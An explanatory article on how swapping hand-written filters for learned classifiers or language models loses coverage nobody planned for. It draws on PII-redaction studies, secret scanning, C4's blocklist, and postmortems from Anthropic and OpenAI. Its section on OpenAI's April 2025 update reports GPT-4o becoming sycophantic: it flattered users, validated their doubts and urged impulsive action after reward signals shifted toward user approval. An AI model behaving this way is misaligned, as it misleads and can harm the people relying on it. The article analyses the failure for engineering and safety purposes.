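# Coverage lost when rule-based filters in AI systems are replaced by learned ones

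## Filters, their replacements and the coverage nobody planned

A filter in an AI system inspects text and blocks, flags or rejects some of it. The simplest filters are hand-written rules, such as a list of forbidden words, a limit on length, a check on output format, or a regular expression, which describes a text pattern such as "three digits, a hyphen, four more digits". Developers now often use machine-learning models instead, which tend to make fewer mistakes at the job the rule's author had in mind. But a crude rule also stops things its author never thought about, and a more accurate replacement may let those through without anyone noticing. Few organisations have published an account of this happening to them, so much of the evidence comes from closely related problems.

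A *heuristic filter* uses hand-written rules. A *learned filter* is a trained classifier, or a language model with instructions, that does the same job. GitHub uses both to scan its customers' code for leaked passwords and keys. According to GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026), its "patterns" are regular expressions plus extra checks, such as a measure of how random a string looks, and they suit secrets with a recognisable structure. Passwords can look like anything, so GitHub uses a model to analyse the surrounding code instead.

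A classifier usually returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. A language model needs only a question or a written policy to reach one. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers, describes two filters for a chatbot's replies. One is a few lines of code that put the reply into lower case and search it for each word on a list. The other passes the reply and a set of criteria to a small language model. Both return a yes or a no to the program, so swapping one for the other is easy.

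### Where filters sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a language model into producing harmful output) by where they act. Some inspect the user's message before the model receives it, some inspect the reply before the user sees it, and some monitor the model's internal states while it runs. Almost all the filters in this last group are learned, because a keyword list has no text to match there, so developers normally replace rules with models at the input or the output. One system can combine several kinds of filter. The guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, has three trained classifiers, a fast engine that blocks slurs and known jailbreak strings, and a step in which the language model revises its own answer.

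Developers also filter training data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that some training sets, such as Google's C4, were filtered with word lists or similar rules, others with toxicity classifiers, and those for Google's Gemma models with both. They then ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and measured how many of the sentences naming a known person each filter removed. The word list from C4 removed between 1.6% and 4.2%, depending on the person's gender and origin, while Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, removed between 0.11% and 0.13%. Two filters with roughly the same purpose can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much they remove, although these counts cannot show which filter was right because they do not separate harmful sentences from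 harmless ones.

The last place is grading in reinforcement learning, where a *verifier* checks each answer from the model being trained and rewards those that pass. The verifier may be a rule that compares the answer with a reference string, or a second model that judges whether the two mean the same thing.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a filter does. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it catches. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category the filter is scored on. With TP for correct hits, FN for misses and FP for false alarms:

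$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The same formulas work for any labelling task. mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* reports an experiment in which a language model wrote about 1,500 regular expressions to sort British parliamentary motions into eight topics. On 1,000 motions held back for testing, the rules assigned 230 correct labels and 41 wrong ones, and they missed 73. Recall is therefore 230 out of 303, or 76%, and precision is 230 out of 271, or 85%. (The "correct" labels themselves came from a language model, so strictly these figures measure agreement with that model.)

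The category strongly affects precision, because any hit outside it counts as a false alarm, whatever the text contains.

### Why teams replace rules

Developers replace rule-based filters with learned ones mostly because of false alarms. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran a rule-based detector over the Pile, a large training corpus, and got 1,275,862 hits for phone numbers. From a hand-checked sample, the paper estimates that about 278,000 of them are real phone numbers.

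A tutoring platform in the United States had a similar problem with its transcripts, which it had cleaned with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data. Presidio combines regular expressions for structured items with a trained tagger for names and places. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, examined 1,000 sessions and found that in 65% of the messages Presidio had redacted, it had removed something that was not personal data. The transcripts were full of arithmetic, and in one of them Presidio had apparently mistaken the decimals of a long division for a driver's licence number.

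Zhou and colleagues then compared Presidio with several language models. Gemini 3 Pro, given a prompt that marked the mathematical passages, had the best combined score. Its precision was 0.888 against Presidio's 0.254, and its recall was 0.764 against 0.747, a difference well within the margin of error. Those overall figures favor the language model, but inside the mathematical passages its recall was 0.618 against Presidio's 0.720. These results call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues never had the original text and built their reference labels with a language model, whose work they checked by hand. Still, the gain in precision is far too large for these limitations to explain, and the lower recall in the mathematical passages is at least a hint that the gain may come with a loss of coverage there.

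The other big reason is that rules match the form of a text and miss its meaning. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Some records held only part of a personal detail, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. Presidio found 2% of these partial mentions, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio also found only 23% of the details written in full, probably because the benchmark has 51 types of personal data and Presidio has no recogniser for many of them. The drop from 23% to 2% happened because partial mentions don't have the form its rules match.

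Context can also show when a filter should not raise an alert. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that a pattern can establish that a string looks like a password or key, but not that the program uses it as one. GitHub added a language-model check that looks at how the code uses each suspicious value, and the check dismissed 75.76% of the alerts that customers had already confirmed as false. The check reviewed alerts from another AI detector, so it did not replace any regular expressions. GitHub says that detection stayed strong but gives a figure only for the false alarms, and its *Finding leaked passwords with AI* calls accurate alerts without noise "always our primary goal". Teams that replace a filter because it raises too many false alarms will naturally judge the new one by how few it raises.

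Language models can also be easier to maintain than rule sets, which grow one special case at a time. A model can follow a written policy and adapt as soon as someone edits the text, an advantage that OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* stressed.

Rules are still used because they are very fast and anyone can read them. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), plain regular expressions took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per call and caught 800 of 900 personal details. Presidio took about 38 milliseconds and caught all 900. The 100 details that the regular expressions missed were all names of people's references, which have no fixed pattern to match.

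### The coverage nobody planned

A filter's false positives sometimes hide information that should be hidden. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) measured how well Presidio masks personal data and found a recall of 1.00 for dates but a precision of only 0.13. Presidio mistook medication quantities and ZIP codes, among other things, for dates. Because a ZIP code helps to identify a person, masking it as a date still removed identifying information.

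Commercial products have the same overlap. Cloudflare, an internet security company, sells a service that stops sensitive data from leaving a customer's network. In *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*, Weaver, Shen and Johnson explain that its pattern for US social security numbers can easily match taxpayer numbers, bank account numbers and phone numbers, and they treat these matches as false positives. When an administrator reports a false positive, the system lowers its confidence in later matches whose surrounding text has a similar meaning. So an administrator who correctly reports a bank account number as a false positive makes the next bank account number in a similar message more likely to get through. Cloudflare has separate checks for some bank identifiers, but customers who haven't switched them on may have been protected by accident, and would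 lose that protection by reporting false positives accurately.

Let $H$ be the set of all harmful cases and $T$ the cases in $H$ that the rule's author meant to catch. Let $R$ be everything the rule flags and $M$ everything the replacement model flags.

- *Intended coverage* is $T$, the harmful cases the author wrote the rule to catch. The rule actually catches $R \cap T$ of them.
- *Incidental coverage* is $(R \cap H) \setminus T$: harmful cases that the rule catches although nobody wrote it for them.
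- *Collateral loss* is $(R \cap H) \setminus M$: harmful cases that the rule caught and the model lets through.

Collateral loss can include targeted cases, since a better model may still miss a few that the old rule caught. Incidental coverage becomes collateral loss only where the model fails to flag the same cases. The definition compares only the rule and the model, so a later filter may still stop some of the cases counted as lost.

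### An invented example

The following case is invented, including all of its numbers. A company's chatbot sends 1,000,000 messages a week. A rule blocks every outgoing message that contains a run of 13 to 19 digits, and the engineer who wrote it was thinking of payment card numbers. (Real rules are usually stricter: Cloudflare's *Predefined profiles* also require a card number to pass Luhn's algorithm, a checksum built into card numbers.)

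In a typical week, 1,000 messages contain card numbers and 200 contain other sensitive numbers. The rule flags 2,000 messages. Of these, 800 contain card numbers and 150 contain other sensitive numbers (100 device or identity numbers and 50 bank account numbers). The remaining 1,050 contain nothing more sensitive than order numbers, and customers complain about the blocked replies. So the company replaces the rule with a language model and asks it whether each message discloses a payment card number. The model flags 950 messages.

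| Messages containing | Total | Rule flags | Model flags | Both flag | Only the rule flags | Only the model flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card numbers | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 780 | 20 | 120 |
| Other sensitive numbers | 200 | 150 | 5 | 5 | 145 | 0 |
| Nothing sensitive | 998,800 | 1,050 | 45 | 45 | 1,005 | 0 |
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 950 | 830 | 1,170 | 120 |

The model does much better than the rule-based filter on the task the company set. It raises card recall from 80% to 90% and card precision from 40% (800 of 2,000) to 95% (900 of 950).

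Of all 1,200 sensitive messages, the rule caught 950, a recall of 79.2%, while the model catches 905, or 75.4%. More sensitive numbers leave the company each week than before, and neither of the card scores reflects this.

In the notation above, the rule's incidental coverage was 150 messages. The collateral loss is 165 messages, made up of 145 of those 150 plus 20 card numbers that the rule caught and the model misses. The model also finds 120 card numbers that the rule missed, so the net loss is 45 messages. A company might reasonably accept 165 other leaks in exchange for catching 120 more card numbers, but it can only weigh that trade if it knows about the 165. In practice it would have to estimate that figure from a labelled sample, and it could not do so if the only labels were "card" and "not card".

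Worse, most of the loss shows up as progress in the card scores. By the card definition, the rule raised 1,200 false alarms a week and the model raises only 50, but 145 of the 1,150 alarms eliminated were real leaks.

The model's errors don't cause this loss. The model's task is to detect payment card numbers, so it is correct not to flag bank account numbers, and the five other sensitive numbers it did flag are, strictly, mistakes. A perfect model would flag all 1,000 card numbers and nothing else. Recall over all sensitive messages would then be 83.3%, higher than the rule ever achieved, but all 50 bank account numbers that the rule used to stop would go out.

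## How a component comes to guard against things it was not built for

The digit rule in the card-number example also stopped bank account numbers, because they too are long runs of digits. This is overbreadth. A component can acquire unplanned coverage in at least three other ways. A limit on the format of an input can block every attack that needs a different format. Other programs, and the people who write them, can come to rely on what the component happens to do. And a component can hide a fault elsewhere in the system until someone removes the component.

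### Overbreadth

A rule can only test for something visible in the text, such as a word or a run of digits, so its author picks a feature that the target cases share. Other texts have that feature too. If a group $g$ contains $N_g$ texts and a share $p_g$ of them have the feature, the rule removes $N_g\,p_g$ texts from that group, whether it is pornography, medical advice or fraud. The rule's author usually has a good idea of $p_g$ for the target but little idea of it for other groups.

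*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the word list used to filter C4, the web corpus on which Google trained its T5 language model. The list's compilers wanted to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. C4's makers used it to remove hateful, obscene and sexual text, discarding any page that contained a listed word.

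C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the list applied, and would have 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without it. So the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list probably also acted partly as a filter against long pages.

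To find out what was on the discarded pages, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 and used a standard algorithm (k-means) to sort them into 50 clusters, based on the words that were frequent on each page but rare elsewhere. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% of removals were not all mistakes, because some of the other clusters were hate speech, which C4's makers also wanted to remove. A cluster's label also describes only its typical page, so individual pages may differ from it.

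They also searched for 22 expressions that mention an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, and measured how closely each went together with removal. The measure was pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(m,r)=\log\frac{P(m,r)}{P(m)\,P(r)}$$

Here $m$ stands for a page containing the mention and $r$ for the list removing the page. A value above zero means that the list removes pages with the mention more often than it would if mention and removal were unrelated. Mentions of sexual orientation scored highest. Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be non-offensive or non-sexual. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of these removals were correct and a substantial minority weren't.

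The differences between dialects were larger, although nobody had chosen dialect as a criterion. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may well misclassify web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but such errors alone probably don't explain a gap this large.

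These findings concern what the list removed by mistake. Dodge and colleagues did not measure its incidental coverage, because they did not look for harmful text outside its target, such as scams or leaked personal details. But a word list that removes pages about infant care because of a few shared words will presumably remove some scams in the same way. They recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora, and the harm to minority dialects is a good reason. A team that follows this advice gets back the medical pages along with everything else the list was keeping out, which could be a lot, given how much more this list removed than a toxicity classifier did in Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison.

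### Format limits

A format limit rejects any text that is too long, contains characters outside a permitted set or has a structure that a parser can't read, regardless of what the text is about. Engineers often add such limits for practical reasons, such as the width of a database column. But if every attack of some kind, including those nobody has invented yet, needs more than 200 characters, a 200-character limit stops them all.

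Suppose a company has a web form with a postcode field that accepts at most eight characters, and replaces the form with a chat window where a language model extracts the postcode from the customer's message. Even if the model finds the right postcode every time, customers can now also send the model several pages of instructions, which would not have fit in the old field.

Parsing checks work similarly. A program that accepts a model's reply only if it is valid JSON (a strict text format for structured data) with the expected fields will also reject refusals, truncated replies and error messages from other programs. Its author was probably thinking only of the next program, which needs those fields. If a language model replaces this check and extracts the fields from free text, it may produce a plausible value from a reply that should have been discarded.

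*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a pipeline for preparing training data that scores each web page for its most likely language and drops the page if the score is below 0.65. According to the paper, pages below that threshold usually contain no natural text at all. A page of menu items or product codes doesn't look much like any language, so a step meant to sort pages by language also removes rubbish. The developers knew about this side effect. Someone who didn't might install a replacement that identifies the right language more often but assigns a language to every page, which would let the rubbish through.

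C4 was filtered with cruder rules. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or that a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. The purpose was to keep natural English, but rules like these will also remove most tables, source code, and lists of names and addresses, harmful or not.

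The best-known audit of C4's filtering, by Dodge and colleagues, started from 1.1 billion pages identified as English. The filters other than the word list removed about 700 million of these, and the word list removed another 30 million. The audit analysed only the 30 million, because the word list was the step with an obvious potential for bias. It therefore did not examine the contents of more than nine-tenths of the removed pages.

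Developers sometimes add a format check because of one fault and get protection against others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that caused its Claude models to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic fixed the misconfiguration and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests detect the symptom, so they should also catch a later fault with a different cause if it produces unexpected characters.

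### Adaptation

Overbreadth and format limits give a rule extra coverage from the start. Its coverage can also grow later as the rest of the system changes.

Programmers call the general effect Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. In *What Is Software Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a book about Google's practices, Winters states it for APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Given enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises. In a Software Engineering Radio interview, *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright said his team edited a comment while tidying up one of Google's core file libraries. Comments are notes for human readers and have no effect on what the program does, but the edit moved the lines below it. Tests began to fail because somebody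 had copied an error message into a test word for word, including the line number.

Programmers can come to depend even on a precaution against this kind of dependence. Hash tables, a common way to store data, return their contents in an order that programmers aren't supposed to rely on, and some programming languages shuffle the order so that nobody can. Winters reports that some code now uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so it would break if the shuffling stopped.

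A filter can gain protective value in the same way. For example, a filter might block long messages before they reach a program that would crash on them, and the program might also check the length itself. An engineer notices that no long message ever arrives and deletes the program's check as redundant. A long message that got past the filter used to be a nuisance, but now it would crash the program, and only the filter prevents that. In the notation of the previous section, the set $H$ of harmful cases has grown although nobody has changed the rule, and the rule's incidental coverage has grown with it.

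Machine learning makes such dependence harder to see, because a model adjusts to its inputs without any engineer deciding that it should. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes several forms of this dependence, based on experience at Google. Programmers use "technical debt" as a metaphor for the extra work that quick solutions create later.

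One form is *entanglement*. A model that takes inputs $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ learns a weight for each that depends on all the others. If the distribution of $x_1$ changes, the best weight for every other input may change too. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They give the example of a model that learns to compensate for an input signal that is systematically off, such as one that reads too high. If another team then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating for an error that no longer exists.

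Entanglement also affects groups of models that cover for each other. As Sculley and colleagues point out, improving one member of such a group can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more with those of the others. This is easy to work out for two filters in a row, where a harmful message gets out only if both miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

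Suppose filter A is a rule that misses 20% of harmful messages, filter B is a model that misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated. Then 2% of harmful messages get past both. Now replace the rule with a second model that misses only 10%, half as many as before. If it happens to miss exactly the messages that B misses, 10% get past both, five times as many as with the worse filter. (The numbers are invented, and complete overlap is the extreme case. With errors that are still unrelated, the swap would cut the leak to 1%.)

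*Undeclared consumers* are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a model writes its predictions to a log, and another team finds the log and builds on it. Sculley and colleagues think this is natural where nothing prevents it, since engineers with a deadline will use the most convenient signal. A filter's verdicts are one such signal. A team that looks for stolen accounts might count how many of each account's messages have been blocked. A more accurate filter would block fewer harmless messages, which would change what that count means without warning the team.

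A *correction cascade* is a more deliberate dependence. A team needs a model for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Others may then build a third on top of the second. Improving the first model can now make the overall results worse, because the corrections fit its old errors. Teams can end up in a deadlock, unable to improve any one part without harming the rest.

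Sculley and colleagues also describe how a model can keep depending on an input after the input's original purpose has ended. In their hypothetical example, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both old and new ones in its database during the transition. New products get only a new number, but a model still uses the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. Predictions for those older products get worse, but tests on new products would not detect the problem.

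These descriptions come from long practice, but the paper does not measure how often the problems occur, and its examples are mostly schematic. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists the earlier paper's concepts of entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers among the debts of AI systems.

One component can adapt to gaps left by another, as T5's tokenizer did to those left by C4's word-list filter. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary so that a language model can read it. T5's developers built their English vocabulary from C4 after the filter had been applied, so the vocabulary lacks the listed words. Dodge and colleagues report that T5's tokenizer splits "sex" into "s" and "ex", for example. A team that later trained T5 on text without the word-list filter would still have a tokenizer shaped by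 it, though nobody has shown that this did any harm.

### Masking at Anthropic

A component masks a fault when it suppresses the symptoms of a defect somewhere else. The system still works, so nobody has a reason to look for the defect. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of a case from August 2025, in which the component was a workaround in the code that chooses Claude's next word.

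A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's program uses *top-p sampling*, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires an operation called *top-k*, which finds the $k$ tokens with the highest probabilities.

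Each of Anthropic's models runs on tens of chips or more, which must coordinate to sort the token probabilities exactly for top-k. Anthropic therefore used an approximate version of top-k, which is faster because it allows mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they should hardly affect the text.

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its program for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature is a setting for how much randomness the program allows. At zero the program should always choose the most probable token, so this was a serious failure. Engineers deployed a workaround for the zero-temperature case.

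The cause was a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's models calculate token probabilities in a 16-bit format, bf16, but the part of the chip that processes them works natively with 32 bits. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, may therefore convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones.

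A simplified example, with an invented procedure and numbers, shows how a token can vanish like this. One operation uses 32 bits and finds that the highest probability is 0.4010. The next operation keeps only tokens whose probability is at least 0.4010, but it uses a 16-bit format, bf16, which rounds the most probable token's probability to about 0.4004. This is below the threshold, so the program discards that token.

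On 25 or 26 August 2025 (its postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the December workaround at the same time because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. They had probably solved the problem they knew about, but approximate top-k contained a separate fault. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Anthropic says that the workaround had been "inadvertently masking this problem". Presumably one patch could hide both faults because both made the same token disappear.

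The fault was hard to trace because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the code for that model as a precaution.

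Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a change like this, has engineers try the model out, and releases to a small group first. None of it caught the problem. The postmortem gives several reasons:

- Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an occasional bad token barely affected the benchmark scores.
- The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic admits to having relied on them too heavily.
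- Privacy controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, which made it harder to find failing examples.
- Two other faults were degrading answers at the same time. One, the misconfiguration that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters, started on 25 August. The other had been sending some requests to the wrong servers since 5 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

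Three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so complaints looked like random variation, and Anthropic had no good way to match them to particular changes.

As a permanent fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which it found no longer slowed the system down as much as it once had, and moved some further operations to 32 bits. It also worked with the compiler's developers on the original fault, built evaluations that better distinguish working code from broken code, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. According to a footnote in the postmortem, exact top-k may include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few users may want to adjust their settings. This is another example of Hyrum's law, because those users had tuned their settings to a system that used an approximation, and correcting it changes the behavior they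 had tuned for.

The engineers' reasoning applies directly to filters, although this case involved no filter and the fault made answers worse rather than letting harmful text out. They knew why the workaround existed, fixed that cause, and concluded that the workaround was no longer needed. That follows only if the workaround did only what its creators intended. A team makes the same assumption when it retires a keyword list because a classifier now handles the list's official purpose.

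### Masking at OpenAI

A component can also stop masking a problem while still in place, if other components begin to outweigh it. OpenAI believes this happened in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

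The update was to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may reflect, for instance, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The balance between them determines how the model behaves after training.

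The April update to ChatGPT combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy directly, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so generally.

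A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone removing a safeguard. Say the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the feedback signal gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the feedback signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by

$$\bigl[0.8(1-w)+0.5w\bigr]-\bigl[0.6(1-w)+0.9w\bigr]=0.2-0.6w$$

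Candour's lead over flattery disappears at $w=1/3$. Above that weight, training favours flattery, although the primary signal gives the same scores as before. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not disclosed its weights. In practice, a dozen small changes could together have the same effect, even if none of them would be enough alone.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a first statement from that week, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

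Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally positive, including those on behaviour. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. This is little reassurance when the suspected fault is a tendency to please, because pleasing users also improves a model's results in the test.

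OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" and that some worried about its change of tone. But its release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the good results. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI relied on the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

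OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It says management went ahead because users of that version came back more often. If so, the missing evaluation was only part of the problem, since people had noticed the loss and management overruled them because of the favourable numbers.

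OpenAI's diagnosis is also less certain than Anthropic's. Anthropic's engineers could reproduce their fault in a short piece of code and send it to the compiler's developers. OpenAI called its explanation, written within a week of the rollback, an "early assessment" and did not support it with an experiment, such as retraining the model with the old balance of signals. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention a primary signal that had been keeping sycophancy down.

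The primary signal also seems to have been an incomplete safeguard even before the update. The New York Times investigation, which appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that OpenAI's leaders were already getting puzzling emails in March, a month before the update. The senders had been having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. The earlier balance of signals had therefore limited the problem at best.

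## Why a learned filter does not inherit the old coverage

A team that replaces a rule usually builds the new filter from a description of the task, a set of labelled examples and a score to improve. The old rule's incidental coverage is missing from all three, because nobody knew about it when they wrote the description or labelled the examples. The new filter may still catch some of the same cases by luck, as the rule did, but it often won't, for five reasons.

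### The task comes from the rule's stated purpose

Before training a classifier or writing a prompt, somebody has to define what counts as harmful. They normally base that definition on the purpose of the old rule. In the card-number example, this meant that even a perfect model would have let the bank account numbers through.

*TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), which describes Stanford's open-source software for removing patients' identifying details from clinical notes, gives an extreme example. It compares several taggers, which are models that mark each identifying detail and its type. Two had no label for ages, locations or web addresses, so their recall on all three was zero. On Stanford's notes, the same two did at least as well as Stanford's own model at finding dates and identity numbers.

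A prompt can leave similar gaps. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. The basic prompt listed the 18 types of identifier in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the details. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local identifiers: 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. HIPAA's list ends with a catch-all for any other identifying characteristic, so the prompt arguably covered them. But it included nothing to indicate that TCH is a hospital and not a medical abbreviation.

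The researchers then added four kinds of local identifier to the prompt, with examples, and misses fell from 61 to 13. The additions came from errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller. The researchers knew what to add only because annotators had already marked these identifiers. A team that replaces a rule usually has no list of what the rule was catching by accident.

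### The training data come from behind the old filter

Even a team with a broad definition of harm may have no examples to go with it, because the old filter affects what ends up in the training set:

1. Users send messages, some of them harmful.
2. The old rule blocks every message that fits its pattern.
3. The product logs the messages that get through. For the blocked ones, the log holds either nothing or just the rule's verdict.
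4. Reviewers label a sample from the log, and the team trains the model on it.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a proper label. Lending is a common example, because a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

The new model is supposed to estimate $P(\text{harmful}\mid x)$ for any message $x$, but its labelled examples all come from messages that the rule let through. Statisticians often correct an uneven sample by giving each case a weight of

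$$\frac{1}{P(x\text{ gets a label})}$$

so that under-represented cases count for more. For a message that the rule always blocks, this probability is zero and there is nothing to weight. Loan officers are at least inconsistent, so a few applicants of almost every sort get a loan. A regular expression makes no such exceptions.

Suppose a messaging service receives 1,000 scam messages a week, and 900 of them contain a shortened link. A rule written against malware blocks every message with a shortened link. Reviewers therefore find only the other 100 scams in the log, and the model learns from those. Its training data contains no shortened links, in scams or in harmless messages. When the team switches off the rule, 900 more scams start to arrive each week. The model may detect many of them from their wording, but the team can't check this beforehand if its test messages come from the same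 log.

If the log keeps the blocked messages, the team can use the rule's verdicts as labels, and the model will learn to imitate the rule. This should preserve much of the incidental coverage. It also preserves the false alarms the team wanted to remove, so someone will probably relabel or delete those examples.

A model trained to imitate another system can also miss things that system catches. Stanford's tagger was trained on labels that a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave to about 13,000 notes that no human had labelled. Posada and colleagues found that the tagger's recall was lower than Gemini's in all nine categories. Both did worst on locations, where Gemini found 66% and the tagger 55%. Gemini is a language model, not a rule-based filter, so this is only a parallel, but a model trained on a rule's labels could well copy the rule's gaps and add some of its own.

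The same tagger found 79% of hospital names in Stanford notes, which resemble its training data, but 39% in notes from another institution. For phone numbers, recall fell from 85% to 56%. Posada and colleagues suspect that the other institution's names and formats were rare in the training notes, although they did not analyse the misses.

### The rule's lucky catches count as errors

A model may still flag a harmful case that its task description leaves out, because the case resembles one that the description includes. It is much less likely to do so if the case is labeled harmless in the training data.

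This happens when reviewers check the old rule's alerts only against the target category, as in the false-positive reports that Cloudflare's system learns from. Teams often put the resulting false positives into the training set on purpose, as "hard negatives", because these are the mistakes they most want the new model to avoid. For an example labelled harmless, the usual training penalty (cross-entropy) is

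$$-\log(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the model's score for harm, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a score of 0.1 costs 0.11, so training pushes the score down for that example and for others like it.

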